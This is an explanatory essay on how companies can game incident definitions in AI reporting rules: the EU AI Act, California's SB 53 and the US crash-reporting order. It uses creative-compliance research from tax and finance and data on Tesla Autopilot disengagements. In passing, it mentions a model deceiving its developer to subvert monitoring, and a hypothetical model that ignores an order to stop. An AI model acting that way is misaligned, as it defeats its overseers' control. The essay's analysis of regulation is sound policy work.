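# How incident definitions in AI reporting rules can be gamed, and how to write them so that they hold

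## What an incident definition contains and which ones are in force

An AI incident reporting rule requires a company to tell a public authority when one of its AI systems has caused harm or, under some rules, has behaved dangerously. Similar duties have long existed for medical devices and computer networks. Rules written for AI now cover automated driving in the United States and the largest general-purpose models in California and the European Union. Another EU rule, for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, is coming. Each of these rules relies on an incident definition, the set of conditions an event must meet before a company has to report it. If an event does not meet all of them, the company can legally leave it unreported.

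Governments want these reports partly because testing has limits. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that checks before release cover the failures that testers anticipate, while real use produces others. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* lists four purposes: early warning of harmful patterns, accountability of companies, quick corrective action by authorities, and public trust. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), known as SB 53, says the state needs prompt reports in case threatening capabilities emerge in the most advanced models.

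Incident definitions differ on whether they cover near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues. The EU's AI Act requires that harm has occurred. Suppose a hospital's triage software ranks a dying patient last and a nurse notices in time to prevent harm. The database would accept the case, but the Act's provision on death and injury would not cover it, even though the software could repeat the error the next week on a ward with fewer nurses.

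### The elements

A definition starts from an event, such as a crash, a death, or the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Some rules count the event only if the AI system was active within a set time window before or after it. A severity threshold sets how much harm, damage or risk makes the event reportable. An attribution rule links the event to an AI system and to the company that must report it, and exceptions exclude some events. Notice is the information that counts as the company knowing of the event, and it starts the reporting deadline.

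Most of these conditions are cumulative. An event is reportable only if

event AND time window AND severity AND attribution AND NOT exception

all hold, so a developer that defeats one term has defeated the whole. Every condition that a drafter adds with an "and" can only shrink the set of reported events, however sensible it looks alone. Alternatives joined by "or" enlarge the set. SB 53 mixes the two. It has four alternative kinds of reportable event, but the fourth, deception by a model, carries a string of conditions of its own. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer, must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and must do so in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer that doubts any of these has an argument for not reporting.

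Drafters can also choose how precise to make each element. A bright-line rule has a checkable condition, such as a number of seconds or dollars, so a company can calculate how to stay just outside it. A standard uses a term that requires judgement, such as "serious" or "material", which is harder to calculate around but leaves more room to dispute whether an incident qualifies.

### The OECD definitions

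Much of the shared vocabulary comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Under its 2024 definition an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of one of four kinds:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
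- violations of human rights, or breaches of law protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of a *serious* AI incident has the same structure, but each harm must be more severe: death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible" disruption, serious violations of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for cases where harm was possible but did not occur.

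The OECD's definitions bind no company. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), is close to the OECD's second definition but differs in ways that matter to a drafter. It covers "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" and omits the OECD's reference to development and use. It does not define "incident", so a serious incident is, somewhat circularly, an incident with serious results. Its clause on fundamental rights also omits the word "serious".

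### Four regimes compared

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, roughly the companies that develop them and put them on the market, to report incidents. Article 55 sets a separate duty for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones. Developers can show that they meet that duty by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Commitment 9 deals with incidents. SB 53 requires "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report critical safety incidents. The US road safety agency's Standing General Order 2021-01, or General Order, requires named carmakers and operators to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver-assistance systems.

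| Element | EU AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 73 | EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | California's SB 53 | US General Order, as amended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to a listed harm | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Unauthorised access to model weights; catastrophic harm; loss of control; deception of the developer by the model | Crash on a public road |
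| Time window | None | None | None | System engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it |
| Severity threshold | Death or serious harm to health; "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights law; "serious harm to property or the environment" | The same harms, plus a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | "death or bodily injury" for weights and loss of control; for catastrophic harm, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, that has materialised; for deception, "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, or a struck pedestrian or cyclist; for automated driving also a tow-away or property damage above $1,000 |
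| Attribution rule | System leads to the harm "directly or indirectly" | Model led to the harm directly or indirectly, or probably did | Incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" | Company makes or operates the vehicle or system; the cause of the crash is irrelevant |
| Exceptions | Medical devices, and providers under equivalent EU reporting law, report only fundamental-rights infringements | Models without systemic risk fall outside | Evaluations designed to elicit deception; risks from public information, lawful federal activity or other software; loss of share value | Lesser crashes of driver-assistance systems |
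| Notice | A causal link or its "reasonable likelihood"; at the latest, awareness of the incident | Awareness of the model's involvement | "discovering" the incident | Information from any source, verified or not |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 5 days; monthly for less serious crashes of automated driving systems |

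Summaries of these texts, including official ones, leave out words that matter. Article 73 requires a provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link between system and incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", with fifteen days as the outer limit. Where the Commission's draft guidance sets out the deadlines, it omits the causal link and ties the whole duty to the moment the provider becomes aware of the incident. This omission hides an incentive to delay investigating, since under the Act's wording a provider that looks for the cause sooner has to report sooner. The two-day deadline covers both critical infrastructure and widespread infringements, meaning unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests across several member states, but Sidhu and colleagues apply it only to critical infrastructure.

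As worded, Article 3(49) does not require an infringement of EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights" to be serious, so any such infringement counts as a serious incident if an AI system led to it, even when it affects one rejected job applicant. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* would have providers report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Commission worries that authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action. That is a fair concern, but the definition does not limit reporting to large-scale interference, so a provider that relies on this limit is relying on draft guidance that conflicts with the text of the Act.

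SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition that governs reporting covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights only if death or bodily injury results. The definition in the law's whistleblower section also covers "damage to, or loss of, property" and foundation models below the frontier threshold. This wider definition helps determine which employees are protected, because the protection covers staff responsible for the risk of such incidents, but it does not widen what the company must report. California therefore does not require a company to report a theft of weights that injures nobody, whereas a signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report a serious breach of that kind. SB 53 also did not cover the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law defines neither "loss of control" nor "discovering".

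### What applies in December 2026

Article 73 has the most confusing status of the four. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. One week earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set their main requirements. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Omnibus does not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter.

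Read literally, the duty to report has applied since August, but it binds nobody yet because it falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the provisions that make a system high-risk do not yet apply. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), reaches the same practical result by giving December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for incident reporting itself. The Omnibus's recitals also support the later dates. Where they move machinery to separate rules, they treat Article 73 as one of the requirements to align with the new high-risk dates. No ruling from the Commission or a court seems to have settled this. A drafter can reasonably treat 2 December 2027 as the first date on which an Article 73 report could fall due.

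Even then, many systems will be exempt. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the recitals, if one unit was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A provider could therefore launch one unit early to exempt later ones, though there is no evidence yet that any provider has done so.

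The Commission's guidance is also unfinished. Article 73(7) set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft for consultation on 26 September 2025 (*AI Act*, 2025), with placeholders where some examples should go. Latvijas Banka still listed the document as a draft after the Omnibus, and no final version appears to have followed. The Omnibus also changed the reporting route for providers under the exclusive supervision of the Commission's AI Office, who will report directly to that office (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). These include companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, with some exceptions.

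The reporting duty for general-purpose models is already in force. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows the chapter on these models applying from 2 August 2025 and enforcement starting a year later. The Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must still report incidents under Article 55. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

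SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers and members of the public can file reports through a portal linked from *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page on the website of Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will have to rely on an anonymised annual summary, which the office must produce beginning on 1 January 2027. The state's register entry for the summary, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists none filed so far. Until one appears, the public cannot tell from official figures whether developers have reported many critical safety incidents or none.

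Two features of the California law affect how well its incident definition will last. Every frontier developer has to report, but the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A state department must review each year whether the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" need updating, but it does not have to review the definition of "critical safety incident".

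New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Sidhu and colleagues note that its final version uses California's definition instead of an earlier one that tied incidents to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. Illinois uses the same definition, so any flaw in California's wording now exists in three states. The current version of the General Order, its third amendment, has applied since 16 June 2025.

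### Gaming, concealment, error and coverage gaps

An authority may receive no report of a harmful event for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Suppose, for example, that a company supplying AI software to hospitals must report any outage longer than 60 minutes.

Gaming means changing conduct, records or classification so that an event falls outside a definition. For example, a company's engineers might restart a hospital's failing software at minute 55, knowing that it will fail again, so that the hospital has two 55-minute outages, each too short to count as an incident, instead of one lasting 110 minutes. If the rule doesn't forbid the restart, this is creative compliance, a lawful form of gaming in which a company satisfies the words of a rule while defeating its purpose.

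Concealment breaks the rule, as when an outage lasts 90 minutes and a manager alters the log to show 50. Gaming starts to become concealment when someone changes the record of what happened. A more careful definition does little to stop someone prepared to falsify the log, but inspection and penalties do more.

People can misclassify an incident honestly, without trying to avoid the report. For example, an engineer records a 70-minute outage as 55 minutes by timing it from the first complaint, which came 15 minutes after the software stopped. The rule should have stated when an outage begins.

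A coverage gap is an event that a rule was meant to catch but does not, whether or not anyone exploited the gap. For example, if the drafter thought of failure only as stopping, the rule will miss software that runs without interruption but recommends the wrong doses, even though its makers did nothing to avoid a report.

A coverage gap may go unexploited until someone notices it, so reading the definition is not enough to tell whether anyone is gaming it. Evidence of gaming has to come from conduct, such as a restart policy introduced after the rule, or outages that have started to cluster just below 60 minutes. Even that cluster could be innocent if the engineers simply got faster at repairs.

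## Why firms keep to the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose

The hospital-software company that restarts its system at minute 55 is using a method that tax advisers and accountants developed long ago. Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, calls it creative compliance in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001). She draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants, regulators and business people, and on research with Christopher Whelan on company accounts. She distinguishes four responses to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly, some pay under protest and some hide the money. People who can afford good lawyers may instead rearrange their affairs so they can argue that the tax does not apply to them.

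The lawyers search the text for gaps, for exemptions that a transaction could fit, and for exact definitions. In Britain, for example, financial firms avoided national insurance, a charge on wages, by paying bonuses in shares, which it did not cover. The government extended the charge to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Firms then switched to fine wine, which was not traded on a recognised exchange but which staff could sell at once for cash. The amendment described the previous scheme so exactly that firms could see which feature to avoid in the next one.

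British companies used a more elaborate scheme to keep debt out of their accounts. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of B's board. The drafters joined the two tests with "or" to widen the definition. Suppose A wants to borrow heavily through B without showing the debt. A takes half the shares, its bank takes the other half, and each appoints three directors, so A meets neither test. But A's directors have two votes each and the bank's have one, so A can outvote the bank six to three. Accountants called the result an orphan subsidiary.

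### Why winning in court does not stop it

An authority can challenge such a device, but McBarnet describes cases in which the authority won and was left worse off. In the Argyll case of 1981, directors had included in their group accounts a company they had not yet fully acquired, arguing that they controlled it in substance. A court convicted them, and the Department of Trade then stated that companies must adhere strictly to the legal definitions. Advisers used the verdict and the statement to defend the orphan subsidiary, arguing that directors could not lawfully include a company that did not meet the definition.

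Advisers can also learn from judges' reasons what to change. In the Ramsay case, the British tax authority defeated a circular scheme of loans and share deals that created an artificial loss. The judges observed that the scheme was "all over by lunch" and had no business purpose. Later schemes ran for longer and came with a business purpose, which the participants took care to record in their minutes. If a regulator won a case against the 55-minute restart because the engineers always restarted the software at the same minute, the next company would vary the timing.

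Regulators have reason to avoid going to court, because they may lose, and then other firms copy the device. One accounting regulator told McBarnet and Whelan that "a daft judge can kill a standard". But firms may treat a regulator's silence as approval and build on it.

Better drafting helped only for a time. The Companies Act 1989 replaced the old tests with a much broader one, based on whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies responded by setting up joint ventures split exactly in half and saying that neither partner had control. McBarnet concludes that creative compliance happens both because any legal text is open to argument and because of an attitude that treats law as "a material to be worked on" and not as a policy to carry out. Redrafting can make a text less open to argument, but it does not change that attitude.

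McBarnet's later interviews, in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (2010), document this attitude among bankers and their lawyers. She quotes a banking lawyer as saying that when the law is inconvenient to a proposal, "the lawyer must get round it". A bank's head of compliance recalled salesmen from investment banks asking young directors why they weren't using a scheme when everyone else was. When American accounting rules tightened after the collapse of the energy company Enron, one international bank published an analysis of possible ways round them. Its "holy grail" was a structure that would spread a company's interests among many parties on paper without spreading the real risks and benefits.

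How to change this attitude is less clear. McBarnet concedes that asking firms to follow a law's spirit is "problematic in many ways", and she offers no case in which such an appeal reduced avoidance. Her most practical example is the agreements that spared several of Enron's banks from prosecution in the United States. Senior executives from every discipline in the firm had to approve complex deals, and the banks could not take part in transactions intended to produce a misleading balance sheet, even if the deals were technically lawful. A reporting rule could adapt the approval requirement by making a named executive sign each decision not to report. That would at least prevent senior managers from saying later that they had not known.

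All this evidence comes from tax and finance, where the sums are large and the advisers experienced. It shows that respectable companies routinely keep to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, and regard doing so as legitimate. We can't infer from it how many AI developers do the same.

### When there is no agreed meaning to evade

McBarnet's account supposes that a firm knows what a rule is for and gets around it. In *Constructing Compliance*, the legal scholar Sol Picciotto (2005) doubts that this is the usual situation. He argues that the meaning of words depends on the habits of the group that uses them, and that anyone applying a general rule to a particular case needs a view of what the rule is meant to achieve. People with different views of its purpose can therefore disagree in good faith even about central cases. Studies of avoidance, he says, tend to assume instead that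 everybody understands the core of a rule and that only cases at the edges are doubtful. When Picciotto asked colleagues and friends which expenses an employee may deduct from taxable income, he found significant differences even among tax researchers, though he does not present this as a scientific survey.

On this view, officials, advisers and firms partly make the meaning of a rule as they argue over it. Picciotto questions the term "game-playing", since players of a game normally agree on its rules. One of his examples is Sir William Vestey, a meat importer who moved his business to Argentina in 1915 to escape British wartime tax. Vestey told a royal commission that he wanted only "equality of taxation with the foreigner", because his American competitors paid almost no British tax. The example supports this view less than it seems to, because Vestey disagreed with the tax authority about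 what the law ought to be but understood what it required. Otherwise he would not have needed to leave.

The banking lawyers in McBarnet's work are also hard to see as sincere dissenters, because they described their own practices as "sailing close to the wind" and were sometimes surprised when a scheme succeeded.

Picciotto's objection is stronger where a term is new, as with SB 53's undefined "loss of control". Suppose a model in a company's test environment ignores an instruction to stop and runs for another minute before engineers shut it down. Two competent engineers could disagree about whether they had lost control of it, even if neither was trying to avoid a report. A regulator that later found the event in the logs could not infer from the missing report that the company had gamed the rule. The 30 seconds in the General Order leave little room for disagreement once a company has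 the data. Picciotto makes the same comparison between a drink-driving law that sets a blood-alcohol level and one that refers to a person's capacity to drive.

He argues that a regulator should build a shared understanding of its rules through continuing contact with those it regulates. *Constructing Compliance* (Picciotto 2007), a later version of the argument, adds that the underlying principles must be widely accepted as fair. In practice, this means publishing rulings on borderline incidents before each company has settled on its own reading. Advisers can still search those rulings for ways around the rules, as they did with the Ramsay judgment.

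People can also break the letter of a rule in good faith. Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson (2021) interviewed people in Britain about the 2020 Covid-19 lockdown for *Creative Non-compliance*. Some had broken the restrictions but maintained that they had respected the purpose of the rules, which they had judged for themselves. A provider would be reasoning the same way if it left an isolated rights infringement out of its reports because it thought the authorities wanted only large-scale ones.

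### Who gives a rule its content, and when

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes a rule, whose content legislators decide before people act, from a standard, whose content a court decides afterwards. For example, a legislature can list the hazardous substances that factories may not release into the water, or it can forbid "hazardous" releases and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

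The choice between a rule and a standard shifts work from one party to another. Rules generally take more work to write, because officials have to settle the answers in advance. With a standard, more of the work comes later, when each company has to predict what a court would decide and the court has to decide it. A rule is therefore worth the extra effort when people will apply it many times. The US road safety agency had to choose 30 seconds only once, and companies can now easily apply the number to every crash. The events in SB 53 should be rare, so by the same reasoning California could sensibly leave "materially increased catastrophic risk" for someone to interpret later.

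That reasoning is weaker when developers report on themselves. A court can decide what a standard means only in cases that reach it, and a developer that decides its model's deception did not materially increase the risk files no report. Usually nobody outside the company will learn that there was a question, so the standard is interpreted only by the developer, which has an interest in the answer.

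Making a rule more precise has a drawback when people report their own conduct. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, observes that it leads some people to gather information only to work out how best to report their conduct, not to behave better. For example, a carmaker might pay for an exact reconstruction of when its software disengaged before a crash, only to learn whether it has to report the crash.

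The sociologist Lauren Edelman's 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* used a survey of 346 American organisations to trace their response to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left much of its meaning open to interpretation. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination policies, which were visible signs of compliance whether or not they changed who got hired and promoted. In later work, Edelman argued that judges came to accept such structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, so the employers' own interpretation became part of what the law meant.

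In Edelman's account, the people who run the new office may believe in it, and nobody has to be cynical. An AI developer could likewise set up an incident review board with a severity scale and careful minutes, and the board could sincerely conclude every time that the event fell short of "material". Langevoort (2016), a legal scholar, writes that consultants sell costly compliance programmes to company directors, with support from in-house staff who want the resources and status, and quotes the remark that "We just don't know if it works." A review board could still do good, since it gives someone inside the company the job of asking whether an event is material. To check more than the written procedure shows, an authority can require the board to disclose how many events it reviewed, how many it reported, and why it did not report the rest.

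### What a developer compares

Suppose now that a developer cares only about money. According to a 2008 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Rule Porousness and the Design of Legal Directives*, economists expect people to follow a rule when breaking it would cost them more than they would gain. What a developer gains by not reporting is the cost of the report. So it reports if

R < A + p × F

where R is the cost of reporting, A is the cost of avoiding the report, p is the chance that an authority both finds the event and proves that the developer should have reported it, and F is the penalty.

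The following numbers are invented.

| Choice | Immediate cost | Chance of penalty | Penalty | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the incident | $2 million | none | none | $2 million |
| Avoid the report by a legal argument | $100,000 | 5% | $1 million | $150,000 |
| Conceal the incident | $50,000 | 20% | $10 million | $2.05 million |

Legal avoidance is by far the cheapest option, and doubling its penalty would add only $50,000 to its expected cost. With a 5% chance of being penalized, the penalty would have to reach $38 million before avoidance cost as much as reporting. If a better definition removes the legal argument, the developer has to choose between reporting and concealing, and reporting is only $50,000 cheaper. If the chance of catching concealment fell from 20% to 15%, concealing would cost $1.55 million, and the developer would save money by falsifying its log instead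 of reporting.

Avoidance and concealment differ mostly in the legal consequences when they fail. When a tax device fails in court, its users owe the tax but escape the stigma of fraud, which is why McBarnet has called creative compliance "fraud insurance". Widen (2012), in *The Arbitrage of Truth*, explains how legal advice strengthens this protection. Criminal liability usually requires proof that people knew they were breaking the law, and a lawyer's opinion is evidence that they did not, even if the opinion was wrong. Before it collapsed in 2008, the bank Lehman Brothers kept up to $50 billion of debt off its balance sheet by recording short-term borrowing as sales, and it had legal advice that the transactions were sales under British law.

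Avoidance is also easier to repeat. Once lawyers have written a policy on what counts as an outage, the company can apply it to every later event, and engineers can discuss it openly. Concealment requires a new lie each time, and any engineer who knows about it could report it to the authorities. The two are not always easy to tell apart, though. The Australian tax commissioner warned in 2000 that competition among sellers of tax schemes had pushed some of them towards fraud.

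### The real maximum penalties

Suppose a large developer in California faces the $2 million reporting cost in the table. Even if it were certain to pay SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation, avoiding the report would cost $1.1 million including the penalty, so better detection alone could not make reporting cheaper. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is at most $100,000. The law's penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum is less than 0.2% of a liable developer's revenue. For smaller developers, the penalty F is zero.

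Penalties under the General Order grow with time. In 2025, federal vehicle safety law allows about $27,900 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. One missing crash report exposes a company to more than California's maximum penalty after 36 days, and to about $10 million after a year. At that point, a 20% chance of detection would be enough to make filing the report cheaper than withholding it, even if filing costs the company $2 million. A single missing report would take more than 13 years to reach the overall limit, but 100 missing reports would reach it in 50 days if they counted as one series.

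These are maximum penalties, and an authority may settle for much less, but they still create different incentives. A carmaker that has missed its deadline has a reason to report today rather than tomorrow. In California, a developer that has missed the 15-day deadline may already face the full $1 million, and a late report would draw attention to the violation.

Firms may treat a penalty this small as a price. *Rule Porousness and the Design of Legal Directives* gives the example of delivery vans that park illegally because their owners count the fines as a cost of business. That can be a tolerable way to ration parking spaces, but it makes less sense for incident reports. The developer most willing to pay would be the one whose report would have been most damaging, and the authority probably needs that report most.

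### What makes a report costly

Governments influence R as well as F, and publicity is often the largest part of R. The US road safety agency names companies in the crash data it publishes, so a carmaker that reports scrupulously can look more dangerous than a rival that doesn't. California keeps its reports confidential, which makes reporting less harmful to developers but also prevents outsiders from noticing when a developer never reports.

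An investigation takes up engineers' time and may lead the authority to ask about earlier events. A report can also expose a company to lawsuits, because it records what the company knew and when, and lawyers for injured people will want to see it. If the news gets out, investors may sell their shares.

The people who decide whether to report may bear these costs differently from the company. Orphan subsidiaries supported share prices and, as McBarnet notes, managers' performance-related pay. A product manager could lose a bonus if a report delays a launch, while any fine for not reporting would fall on the company years later.

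### When reporting is the cheaper choice

The calculation so far treats each incident as the developer's only dealing with the authority. In reality a large developer meets the same officials again and again, over new models, government contracts and future legislation. If they catch it avoiding one report, they may distrust everything else it tells them. Call the cost of that lost trust L and add it to the penalty:

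R < A + p × (F + L)

With the earlier numbers for legal avoidance, reporting is cheaper than avoidance once L exceeds $37 million. For a company with revenue in the billions, a delayed launch or a lost contract could cost more than that. L applies even when the avoidance was lawful, because customers and legislators can reject "perfectly legal" as an excuse. McBarnet saw public anger at technical compliance grow after Enron and again after the banking crisis. But many of the banks in that crisis had dealt with the same regulators for decades and avoided their rules anyway.

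Companies have reasons to disclose incidents voluntarily. A company that reports first can explain the event before a journalist or a former employee does, and show what it has already repaired. If the authority shares what it learns, the company also benefits from its competitors' reports, although it would get that benefit without reporting. Some managers report because they think they should. The *Harvard Law Review* note accepts that social norms and moral commitment complicate the economic model, and a realistic account of how companies behave has to allow for people like McBarnet's willing taxpayers.

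These considerations favour reporting more strongly when outsiders can see the event. When an automated car kills a pedestrian in the street, the police and witnesses know within minutes, so the company gains little by staying silent and may suffer badly for it. When a model deceives its developer on an internal server, or an intruder copies the model's weights, there may be no outside witness. The chance of detection is then close to zero, and multiplying it by even a very large L gives a very small number. For such events, the developer's decision depends heavily on its own attitude and on how much room for argument the definition leaves.

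## Setting the time window

Anyone with a system's logs can check whether an incident falls within a time window, but the developer may be able to change when the system stops. For example, driving software can hand control back to the driver just before a crash, so a rule that covers only systems active at impact would not apply.

### Disengagement just before a crash

*Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in June 2022, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit vehicles at emergency and roadwork scenes. It found that Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than one second before the first impact.

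The 16 intervals average less than one second, so they add up to less than 16 seconds. None can be as long as 16 seconds, and at most three can be longer than five. A 30-second window before impact therefore covers all 16 crashes, and a five-second window covers at least 13. A rule that counts only systems active at impact misses every crash in which Autopilot disengaged even half a second earlier.

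The news site Futurism wrote that the finding cast doubt on crash reports that had seemed to clear Autopilot. That doubt is reasonable, because "Autopilot was off when the car hit" can be true and still mislead. But the finding does not show that Tesla built the system to avoid reports. The investigators did not say why Autopilot stopped in each case. Twelve of the 16 crashes happened before NHTSA issued the General Order in June 2021, and the older federal crash reports did not identify which vehicles had such systems. Once the order was in force, it covered any system engaged in the 30 seconds before a crash, so stopping one second before impact would not have exempted Tesla from reporting.

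A system can also stop at that moment for innocent reasons. A driver who notices the danger late may brake or grab the wheel, which normally switches the system off. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which closed the investigation, covers 135 Autopilot crashes with data on the driver's response. In 82% of them, the driver braked only in the last second or not at all. That figure combines late reactions with none, so we can't use it to work out how many of the disengagements came from drivers. The software may also stop by itself when it meets something it cannot handle, leaving the response to the car's automatic emergency brakes, which intervened in about half of the 16 crashes.

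Handing over control less than a second before a crash doesn't help the driver, and it may be bad design. But after reviewing 956 crashes, NHTSA concluded that the problem was that Autopilot had not done enough to keep drivers engaged. In the crashes with video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. Yet in the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023. NHTSA did not allege in its closing analysis that Autopilot disengaged to keep crashes out of the reports.

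That analysis also gives a better reason for a look-back than the 16 crashes do. In 111 of the 956 crashes, the driver appeared to have cancelled the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. NHTSA uses "Autopilot" to mean both functions working together, so by that definition Autopilot was off when these cars crashed, usually after drifting out of their lane. The investigators studied 55 of the 111 in detail, and 43 of those happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. A rule that covered only crashes with Autopilot on at impact would have missed these cases, even though nobody was trying to evade it.

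In its own published safety figures, Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was deactivated within the five seconds before it, rather than applying an at-impact rule. It counts all crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. It applies the same five seconds to Full Self-Driving, its more capable driver-assistance system. Tesla's reason, quoted in Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data*, is that drivers need time to recognise a hazard and take over. In another statement, quoted in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, Tesla says the rule also captures cases where "the system aborts on its own shortly before impact".

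The company counts crashes that happen within five seconds of a disengagement, which suggests it did not design the disengagements to hide crashes. Five seconds is still more favourable to it than 30 would be. The office of US Senator Markey criticised the difference because dangerous automated driving can force a driver to take over moments before a collision. That is a reason to count crashes that follow a takeover, but many such takeovers would fall within five seconds anyway, so the longer window needs a different justification.

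### The 30-second look-back

The General Order's window runs from 30 seconds before a crash until the crash ends, as it did in the first version (Hogan Lovells, *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS*, 2021). That version, NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), did not define "engaged". *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) lists a revised definition of the word among the second amendment's main changes.

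The current definition, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), includes crashes in which someone tried to transfer partial or full control to the system, "even if the attempt is rejected, aborted, or underway" during the same period. "Aborted" here refers to an attempt to switch the system on, not to the Tesla finding. When a system that has been driving disengages, the 30-second look-back makes the crash reportable.

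The wider definition deals with the opposite problem, a crash after the software fails to start. Suppose a driver presses the button on a motorway and looks down at a phone. The software doesn't start because the lane markings are too faint, and the driver doesn't notice. Twenty seconds later the car leaves the road. A rule about systems "in use" would not cover the crash because the software never drove the car, although its confusing response to the button may well have caused the crash. Under the General Order, the failed attempt to start the software is enough to make the crash reportable.

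When the agency had to seek renewed approval for collecting the reports in 2026, the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), proposed shortening the window to five seconds. This would match United Nations Regulation 171, which many countries apply to driver-assistance systems. The Alliance cited the benefit of common international standards but gave no figures on how many crashes the change would remove from the reports.

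In May, NHTSA refused to change the 30-second window. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives three reasons. People need time to move between automated and manual driving. They may also suffer "mode confusion", being wrong about whether they or the software are in control. Finally, a different window would make it hard to compare new reports with old ones. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and has asked for more data and research on the window in the meantime. Without a regulation or a further extension, the reporting duty ends in April 2028, three years after the third amendment.

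The arguments about handover and confusion justify a window longer than the handover itself, but not 30 seconds rather than 20 or 40. The comparability argument would apply equally to any number the agency had chosen in 2021. Neither side counted the crashes that fall between five and 30 seconds. In the closest available data, 12 of the 55 accidental overrides are not among the crashes that came within five seconds, but NHTSA does not give the timing of those 12.

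The possibility of gaming gives a firmer reason for a long window. For 109 head-on Autopilot crashes, NHTSA worked out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

Suppose a carmaker designed its software to hand back control as soon as it detected a hazard, and the software could detect hazards from as far away as an attentive driver can. With a five-second window, up to 59 of these 109 crashes would no longer count. With a 30-second window, only the 19 in the top row could be excluded, and only if the hazard had been visible for more than 30 seconds. There is no evidence that any carmaker has done this. As a working rule, though, the window should be longer than the advance warning the system can have of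 an event. Otherwise the company can program the system to hand back control early enough that the event doesn't count.

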